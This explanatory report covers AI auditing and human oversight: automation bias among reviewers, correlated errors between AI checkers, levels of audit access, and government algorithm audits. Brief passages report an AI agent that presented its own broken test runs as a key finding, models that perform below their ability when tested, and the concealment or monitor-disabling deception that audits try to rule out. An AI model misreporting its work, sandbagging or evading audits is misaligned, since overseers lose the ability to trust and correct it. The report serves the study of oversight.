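On average, 4.0% of a student's probes succeeded without the agent's help and 14.2% with it. Overall, 11 of 248 probes succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either session. Students also tried more kinds of attack with help, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. Even the probes they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session, so they may have learned from the agent's suggestions. Some students, though, felt that the examples had narrowed their thinking.

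However, the students decided whether a probe had succeeded. The increase may have come partly from better probes and partly from students being more ready to see a failure once the Detector had reported one. Severity ratings have the same problem. Students rated 43% of assisted probes as high or critical, against 14% of unassisted ones, but the probes were also different. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge each conversation independently, without knowing which session it came from.

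The students changed little of what the AI gave them to review. The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted turns. Students chose the same failure category as the Detector on 264 of them, or 96%, and the same severity on 222. They submitted 160 reports with a draft available, 150 of them without edits. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

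High agreement does not by itself prove automation bias, here or among the Spanish police who used VioGén. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. The careful reviewer in the table would agree about as often, and so would a reviewer who caught no errors and wrongly changed one right answer in twenty. Distinguishing these reviewers requires independent knowledge of the right answers.

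Other results from the study are more concerning. Students recorded only 51 successful probes in the assisted session, so they must have kept the Detector's category on at least 213 turns that they did not count as successes. Several complained that it flagged harmless replies. They seem to have doubted many of its findings but left its labels in the record, so counting the labels would make the shopping assistant look much worse than counting the successes. The unedited reports also suggest a lack of careful review, though novices with 12 minutes and nothing at stake may not behave like professionals who have to sign their work.

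### Experiments with professional auditors

Early experiments found evidence that auditors are reluctant to rely on AI, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate of a hard-to-value item. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was greatest when management had used relatively objective inputs. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that vague explanations led to judgements that indicated algorithm aversion.

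In this setting, the machine's evidence contradicted management's figure. Auditors who discounted the evidence ended up closer to that figure, so their distrust of the machine, which can look like professional scepticism, made them less sceptical of the client.

More recent experiments have looked at what makes auditors accept or resist AI. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) reports on work by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, who asked experienced auditors to value a patent with advice from an algorithm. When the value was very uncertain, the auditors relied more on an algorithm that learned from new information than on one that did not, but the difference was much smaller when the value was less uncertain. A learning algorithm may well suit a changing market, but it can be harder to inspect, and the auditors' preference is not evidence that its estimates were better.

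*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors' aversion to AI is partly a way to protect their self-esteem. In the experiments, a client proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A valuation specialist always pointed this out, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied. Auditors gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI if they had just written about their weakest professional skills, which often included digital ones, but not if they had written about their strongest. The researchers recruited experienced auditors through major firms in the Netherlands and had them work on paper to avoid distractions (Moone, *Study*, 2026).

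Other experiments found auditors too willing to rely on a tool instead of their own judgment. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, predicted that auditors would use cues from automated tools instead of searching for information themselves, and found results consistent with this. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which a data test revealed a warning sign of fraud. Of the auditors who had developed the test themselves, 54% called for more work and raised the matter with their supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test. The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker sense of ownership, according to North Carolina State University.

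That test was conventional data analysis, but the finding may matter more for AI, because when a firm's central team builds and certifies a tool, almost every auditor who uses it has inherited it.

Auditors thus show both biases. They may resist a machine that contradicts a figure, and search less carefully when a machine has already searched. These experiments mostly test a single judgement, so a firm cannot use them to estimate c and f for a language model that produces hundreds of outputs. There is still little evidence on generative AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments in which auditors would either work on a bank's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, but the proposal has no results.

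### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-known remedy for over-reliance on AI is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing technique. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such techniques reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less than easier interfaces.

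Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Half the participants classified each recording first and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's. Overall they did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the other group. Their initial judgements had not become less accurate, but they had become less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI because they had read that it was 96% accurate. If so, an audit firm that advertises a tool's high test scores could weaken the human review meant to catch the tool's errors. Deciding first may still help people keep their own skills.

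Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* finds that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a tool that reviews contracts, this suggests that a page reference to the lease clause is better than a fluent paragraph about why the clause is a lease.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, offering participants several answers did little to help them. When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, participants who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values.

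Making corrections easier looks more promising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Audit software often requires a written reason for overruling a result but not for accepting it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would at least remove that difference.

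Supervisors can also influence how auditors use tools. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' beliefs about a tool's sophistication biased their judgement. The bias disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that the auditors had not been sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement.

The writing exercise that Peecher and colleagues tested reduced aversion, and in a second experiment, auditors who did it gave more weight to AI-based advice than those who did a neutral exercise. But the advice in their audit case was always sound. A firm would also need to know whether more confident auditors can reject bad advice, or whether the exercise makes them accept more advice, good or bad.

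Reviewers can check an AI's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work contained hidden defects, such as faulty rules for refunds. They did some additional checking in 91.7% of cases in the first round, but over both rounds their checks exposed the defect in only 35 of 71 cases. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. People were about as likely to check in the second round, but their checks were better aimed and exposed the defect 57% of the time, up from 42%. For an auditor, a better-aimed check might be to recalculate one refund from the original sale rather than reread the agent's summary of all of them.

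### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, so the policies do not provide the intended protection. They also make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the system. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person.

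The argument applies widely because so many laws depend on human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human review the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and asks what must be true of the reviewer for it to work. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

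In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable. He argues that democracies should build checks around the people who oversee AI, as they have long done with fallible officials. On this view, evidence that individual reviewers miss errors is a reason to design better institutions.

Green's first premise may also be too sweeping. The participants in the heart-sound experiment overruled a completely broken AI more than half the time, and the evidence of automation bias is weaker when experts do familiar work. Whether oversight works also depends largely on the standard used. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without it. Their participants met the first standard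 only when the AI was bad, and they failed the second whenever the AI's accuracy was 60% or lower.

These replies weaken the claim that oversight cannot work, but not Green's demand for evidence. An auditor can make the same demand of a benefits agency whose policy requires a caseworker to review every fraud flag. The agency could plant known errors among the flags and record how many the caseworkers catch and how many correct flags they overturn. Without such evidence, the auditor has little reason to set control risk lower because of the review.

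## When there is more output than people can check

Even a caseworker or auditor who is good at catching errors can check only so many items in a day. Suppose an AI tool reads a company's payments, flags 20,000 of them as unusual and writes a conclusion on each, such as "duplicate invoice" or "no problem found". If checking one conclusion takes three minutes, checking all of them takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person.

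If the audit team has only 100 hours, checking every item would leave 18 seconds for each, which is little better than signing them off unread.

### Four ways to reduce the work

The table compares four other responses, on the assumptions that the tool's conclusion is wrong for 5% of the items (1,000 of them) and that people recognise every error in the items they check. The second assumption is optimistic.

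| Response | Items people check | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample | 2,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Check the riskiest items | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Raise the threshold for flags | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Use a second AI with independent errors | 1,280 | 900 | 100 |
| Use a second AI with shared blind spots | 780 | 400 | 600 |

The random sample finds the fewest errors, but it is the only response that lets the team estimate the total number. If the team finds 100 errors in a sample of 2,000 items, it can estimate that all 20,000 contain roughly 800 to 1,200. However, a single fraudulent payment has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample.

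Checking the riskiest items finds more errors if the risk ranking is good. The table assumes that the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors, and the team cannot test that assumption by checking only that tenth. To test it, the team could check the 1,500 riskiest items and a random 500 of the rest. If 14 of those 500 were wrong, the 18,000 unchecked items would probably contain about 500 more errors.

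Raising the threshold leaves the same errors undetected as checking only the riskiest items, if both use the same risk score. But the other 18,000 items are no longer flagged, so the audit file shows 2,000 flags, all of them checked. Raconteur lists a tool's sensitivity setting among the basic things for auditors to review. A reviewer of the file would need to know who changed the setting and what the tool stopped flagging as a result.

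None of these three responses covers payments that the tool never flagged. Letting the tool refer doubtful items to a person helps only with the errors it marks as doubtful.

### The arithmetic of an AI checker

A second AI can read all 20,000 conclusions so that people check only the ones it disputes. If the first model is wrong on 5% of items and the checker independently misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of items remain wrong (0.05 × 0.10). If the two models tend to make the same mistakes and the checker misses 60% of the errors, 3% remain wrong.

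The worse checker would also create less work for people. Suppose each checker wrongly challenges 2% of the 19,000 correct conclusions, which is 380 items. The better checker would send people 1,280 items, or 64 hours of work, and the worse one 780 items, or 39 hours. A firm that judged a checker by time saved or by how few disagreements it raised would prefer the one that left six times as many errors.

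Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much the overlap matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of items both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the first model is wrong on 5% of outputs and the checker on 10%, both are wrong on 0.5% of outputs when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and on 3% when ρ is 0.38. The maximum is 5%, when the checker makes every mistake the first model makes and so catches none of them.

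### How often models make the same mistakes

Measured error correlations are close to the one in the bad case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and the correlation between errors in their written answers averaged 0.25. With these correlations, the formula above gives 3.0% and 2.1% of items left wrong. Neither experiment used audit work, and the models in Kohli's had error rates far above 5%, so these percentages are only rough guides.

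Models that err on the same item often give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to alert a reviewer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

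Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's experiment, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not reliably select it.

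Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when every answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen also proved that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail together, so a firm would have to measure that directly.

People also make shared mistakes, but apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

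### Whether a different model helps

Audit firms may not avoid many shared errors by buying the checker from a different company. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal states. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This may be because a less similar checker makes more errors of its own.

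Using several different models seems more useful when the task is to find errors in a document. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six AI systems on finding errors planted in scientific papers. The systems had similar overall detection rates but found different sets of errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model together found 56.7%. The different model may just have been a better reviewer, because two reviews by it did almost as well as the mixed pair. The 56.7% also came from one of the better combinations of runs, and even that pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

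Running the same model again is a weaker check. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the kind of task that firms assign to junior auditors, such as tracing recorded sales to orders, invoices and shipping documents. The best model passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt and 44% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 69% chance of success, the model would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of the tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, where another attempt would often fail too.

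### Checkers that favour or repeat earlier work

An AI checker may also be biased towards its own answers. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a person corrected the AI's error in an audit file, a checker with this bias might recommend undoing the correction.

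Similar bias appears in hiring. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* describes simulations in which candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates. Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and could increase it.

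Checkers that see earlier findings may just repeat them. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model checked the work of a chain of AI agents. When the work was sound and no agent had reported a problem, the checker raised no false alarms in 7,996 cases. But when an agent had wrongly reported a problem, the checker blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with one model and 63% with another. It reported a defect in only about 40% of the cases that had one.

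One possible remedy is to give the checker the contract or invoice but hide the first model's conclusion, though the evidence for this is still thin. In Song's experiment, a model scored only 1.5 points higher when it reviewed its own work in a new session than when it could see the earlier conversation, and the difference may be due to chance.

### Checks without a language model

A conventional program that recalculates a figure does not share a language model's blind spots. In *AUDITFLOW* (2026), a team of AI agents acting as junior and senior auditors checked structured financial reports and were right 87.7% of the time. A rule-based checker without a language model was right 86.7% of the time, and a single AI agent 68.6%. For checks with clear rules, the rule-based checker provided most of the benefit.

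Recalculation and AI review can also complement each other. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested both on numbers in papers written by an AI agent. Recalculation missed cases where the agent had calculated a slightly different quantity from the one it described. The AI reviewer missed numbers it never listed and some rounding errors. Together they caught every error people had found, though people may have missed some. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends rule-based checks for the most important points, rather than more AI models.

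A program can recalculate a lease liability from the payments and the discount rate. But if the AI took the wrong payments from the contract, the result will be precise but wrong, so a person or another system still has to compare the inputs with the contract.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for statements that have an exact opposite. An auditor could ask a model separately whether a contract contains a lease and whether it contains none. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and the auditor can see this without knowing the right answer. But a model that gets both answers wrong would pass.

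### Where the next reviewers will learn

Automation may remove the work that teaches people to recognise errors. A junior auditor who has traced hundreds of sales by hand may notice that one shipment left before the customer placed the order. If AI does the tracing, the auditors who review its work in ten years may never have learned what normal records look like.

They may need that experience more than today's reviewers do, because the errors that remain can be hard to recognise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment run by the model GPT-6 Astra. Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The conclusion would be wrong even if the arithmetic were perfect, and a reviewer would have to understand the experiment to see why.

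KPMG cut its graduate intake by about a third, from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2025, according to Raconteur, which links such cuts across the profession to AI. Phil Broadbery, head of technology at the audit firm PKF Littlejohn, told Raconteur that the consequences would become very apparent in five to ten years. The figures measure only intake, so any loss of skill is a prediction. A smaller group of trainees could be trained just as well, and firms also hire fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI.

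*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. These were also experienced doctors who may have lost a skill, whereas the concern in auditing is that juniors will never develop the skills they need.

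The opposing view is that much junior work teaches little after the first few weeks, and that auditors would develop better judgement by spending that time on difficult estimates and client conversations. Broadbery wants juniors to start judgement-based tasks earlier and to learn how to question AI output. That could work if firms use the time saved for training, but they could also use it to lower fees or take on more clients. Both the claim that freed time will improve judgement and the claim that skills will decline are predictions.

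Firms can keep some of the old training and get a better check on their AI. Juniors could assess a random 200 of the 20,000 payments without seeing any AI output, and a senior auditor could review their answers. At 15 minutes per payment, the juniors' part would take 50 hours. With a 5% error rate, the first model would be wrong on about ten of those payments. An independent checker would miss about one of the ten, while a checker that shares the first model's blind spots would miss about six.

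## What an auditor can find out about an AI system

An audit firm can have juniors assess 200 payments by hand because it has the payment records and runs the tool. An auditor who examines someone else's AI system may have neither the records nor control of the system.

### Kinds of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a benefits agency's AI system unfairly flags foreign claimants for fraud. The easiest evidence to get is what the agency has published. Public documents can show whether the agency promises that a caseworker will review every flag, but not whether caseworkers do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about leading AI systems rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

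With black-box access, the auditor can send queries to the system and see its outputs, but not how it produces them. For example, the auditor might submit two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality. The outputs can show whether that difference alone triggers a flag, but not whether the developers knew about the problem or tried to prevent it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

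Logs and deployment data show what the system did in real use. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes in this category the instructions in force, the documents the system can search and the actions of AI agents. An auditor can use these records to count, for example, how many foreign claimants the system flagged in March and how many of those flags caseworkers overturned. The auditor can tell whether the flags were right only if someone investigated the claims and recorded the outcome.

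Internal access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. It can help an auditor find out whether the model infers a claimant's nationality from other details, but not what caseworkers do with a flag. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a similar test for a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. If a second program cannot tell from the chatbot's intermediate values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless conversations. But the second program may be too weak to find the difference, and the paper describes such methods as imperfect.

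Some owners also share their training data and methods. The same data can produce models that behave quite differently, as Cen and Alur explain, so these records are better for questioning a developer's choices than for predicting what the system will do. Around 2017, for example, Facebook weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts with angry emoji reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula early could have asked the company to justify it.

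Auditors can interview staff to find out whether managers discourage caseworkers from overturning flags, as some managers did in the Polish job centres. Staff may have reasons not to be frank, and interviews cannot establish how often the system is wrong.

Auditors often describe their access as black-, grey- or white-box, but "grey-box" has two meanings. In *AI Forensics* it means logs and deployment data without the model's internals. For Casper and colleagues it means a limited view of those internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible output. If a report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell which kind the auditor had.

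### Whether queries are enough

As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside auditors tested the leading commercial models mainly by querying them. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. A query can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there are no failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

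Later that year, Cen and Alur argued that a meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the system, but often doesn't require full access to the development process. A test that uses only inputs and outputs still works after a developer rebuilds the model, and an auditor can apply it to competing products. But Cen and Alur accept that an auditor can't learn about a developer's intentions or practices from queries, so their position is closer to the earlier paper's than the two titles suggest.

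Which view is more useful depends on the question. A few thousand queries may be enough to compare how often a system flags two groups of claimants. To show that a model will almost never help someone build a weapon, an auditor would need far more queries than anyone could run.

### What a run of clean tests proves

If a system fails a share p of the time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

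(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

For an agency that handles 200,000 claims a year, a failure rate of 1% means 2,000 mishandled claims. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

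The tests must also be independent. If an auditor writes ten claims and submits each in 30 slightly different wordings, the system may treat all 30 alike. In the worst case, the 300 submissions amount to only ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose all 300 test claims were typed, but 20% of real claims are scans of handwritten forms, and the system mishandles one scan in ten. Its real failure rate is then 2%, twice the 1% upper bound the rule gives, even if it never fails on typed claims. A random sample of real claims would avoid this error, but only about 60 of 300 would be scans. If the system handled all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for scans would still be about 5%.

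Even a representative sample can become outdated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find unplanned uses for it. For instance, claimants might learn which phrases trigger a flag and stop using them.

### When the system changes after the audit

Test results from one version of a system may not apply to the next. If an agency updates its system every month and an auditor runs 300 tests on each version without a failure, the auditor will have 3,600 successful tests after a year, but only the last 300 will be of the current version. Without evidence that the updates made no difference, the upper bound on the current version's failure rate is 1%, not the 0.1% that 3,600 tests of a single version would support.

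An AI system can change after an audit even if its model does not. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the parts around a model, such as its standing instructions, its filters or the sources it searches. A small change to a filter can greatly change what the system does. They warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

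They also suggest matching the timing of an audit to how quickly each part changes. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor its outputs automatically and continuously. Vadlamani and colleagues likewise treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system has broken a set limit. But the right answers may arrive late or never. An agency may take a year to establish whether a flagged claim was fraudulent, and may have replaced the system by then.

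### When the audited version is not the deployed one

A company may run several versions of a model at once, including previews for partners, custom versions for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An accurate audit of the best-known version can still mislead readers about the others.

Cen and Alur's claim that black-box test results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice is true only if the auditor tests the deployed version and nobody has adjusted it for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Vadlamani and colleagues mention, had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

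An auditor can compare the tested version's answers with those of the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical "signatures" of a model's behaviour for this purpose. An auditor with access to the logs could also run a random sample of past claims through the tested version and check whether the results match those the claimants received. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor would have to look for a pattern of differences rather than a single mismatch.

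### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

An auditor can ask a language model why it flagged a claim, and it will usually give a plausible answer. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation behind the flag. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' justifications tended not to match their actual reasoning.

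If the model's explanation for flagging a claim is that the claimant's income had changed suddenly, the auditor can resubmit the claim with a steady income. If the flag remains, income was not the deciding factor. If the flag disappears when the auditor restores the original income and changes only the postcode, the explanation left out something important. One pair of claims proves little about the whole system, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison on many claims. Casper and colleagues warn that methods that alter inputs and observe the outputs can still misidentify causes. For example, a postcode might matter only in combination with the claimant's age.

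Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says this text can help an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do a task or is refusing to do it. Auditors can treat a model's reasons much as they treat a manager's explanation of an odd figure, as a lead to follow up with other evidence.

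### Levels of assurance for AI companies

An audit's conclusion depends heavily on access, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of leading AI companies state which of four AI Assurance Levels they worked at.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Can detect | May miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice |
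| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some internal access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment | Deception that disables the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

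They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible yet in January 2026. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Level 1 was also the best anyone had achieved in practice. At that level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, and some professions would not call the result an audit. A reader used to audited accounts, which provide reasonable assurance, could easily expect too much from Level 1.

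The levels differ largely in how much deception an auditor can rule out. A company might hide a system or prepare one for the test, and a model might perform below its ability when tested. Auditors can make such deception harder by keeping their tests private, choosing their own samples, and comparing the company's account with hard-to-fake evidence, such as records of how much computing power it used.

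Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how much time they have. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An assessor embedded in the AI company who can only send queries, but has two months to follow up odd results, may learn more than evaluators with full access for four days.

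The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

### Access by law

Most outside evaluators of leading AI models need the company's consent and work under a contract negotiated with it. Brundage and colleagues write that the company can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. They want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can, but this may be difficult for an evaluator who hopes for another contract.

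The law lets the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch central government, see all information relevant to its work without consent, including confidential information, according to the court's *Position and powers*. This covers ministries and bodies with public tasks, such as the national police. But the court has no right to inspect the revenue and spending records of municipalities and provinces, and can only ask them to cooperate.

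The court found in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that it could analyse the government algorithms it audited and that they were not black boxes. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested nine algorithms against basic requirements, and only three met them all. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photographs, and could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

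Few of these findings required advanced technical methods. An auditor can discover that nobody checked for bias by asking for evidence of a check. Querying the photograph algorithm from outside might have shown that it rejected some groups more often, but not that the office responsible for it had no way of knowing this.

More recently the court examined iTrechter, a police algorithm that searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that suggest crime. In its audit of the justice ministry for 2025, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the court checked how the police dealt with 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment.

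The court could not establish whether iTrechter helped the highway team it studied. Officers decide from experience which of the system's hits to follow up, and the police did not track the outcomes, so nobody could say how many hits officers pursued or how many of those produced a result. A legal right to see records does not help if the records do not exist. This is one reason Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability, the capacity of a system for independent assessment, from transparency. Publishing all of iTrechter's code would not have made it possible to measure the system's results.

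The Netherlands Court of Audit also has far more systems to audit than it can handle. For its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. According to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), a junior interior minister, the court examined three algorithms in each yearly audit of the ministries. At that rate it would need more than 140 years for all 433, so it has to concentrate on the riskiest. But it found that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, so an auditor who relied on those classifications might never look at a dangerous system.

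### Systems that nobody listed

Only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems were in the government's public register, so the court learned about most of them by asking. In New York City, the state's auditor found that even the city government lacked a complete list.

The New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, first audited New York City's management of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly implemented each of the first audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City agencies did not report clearly on the tools they used. There was also still no agreement on what counted as AI, so an agency that regards its scoring formula as ordinary software could leave it unreported in good faith.

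City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relied on agencies to declare their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest yearly report, in March, had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to analyse the agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else.

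The 2023 audit included an example of how a tool can stay off the list. According to the local newspaper Forum, the city's buildings department let its facade inspectors use AI to look for defects, alongside any required hands-on inspection, but did not require them to report using it. If such a tool regularly missed a certain kind of crack, an auditor might not know there was a tool to test.

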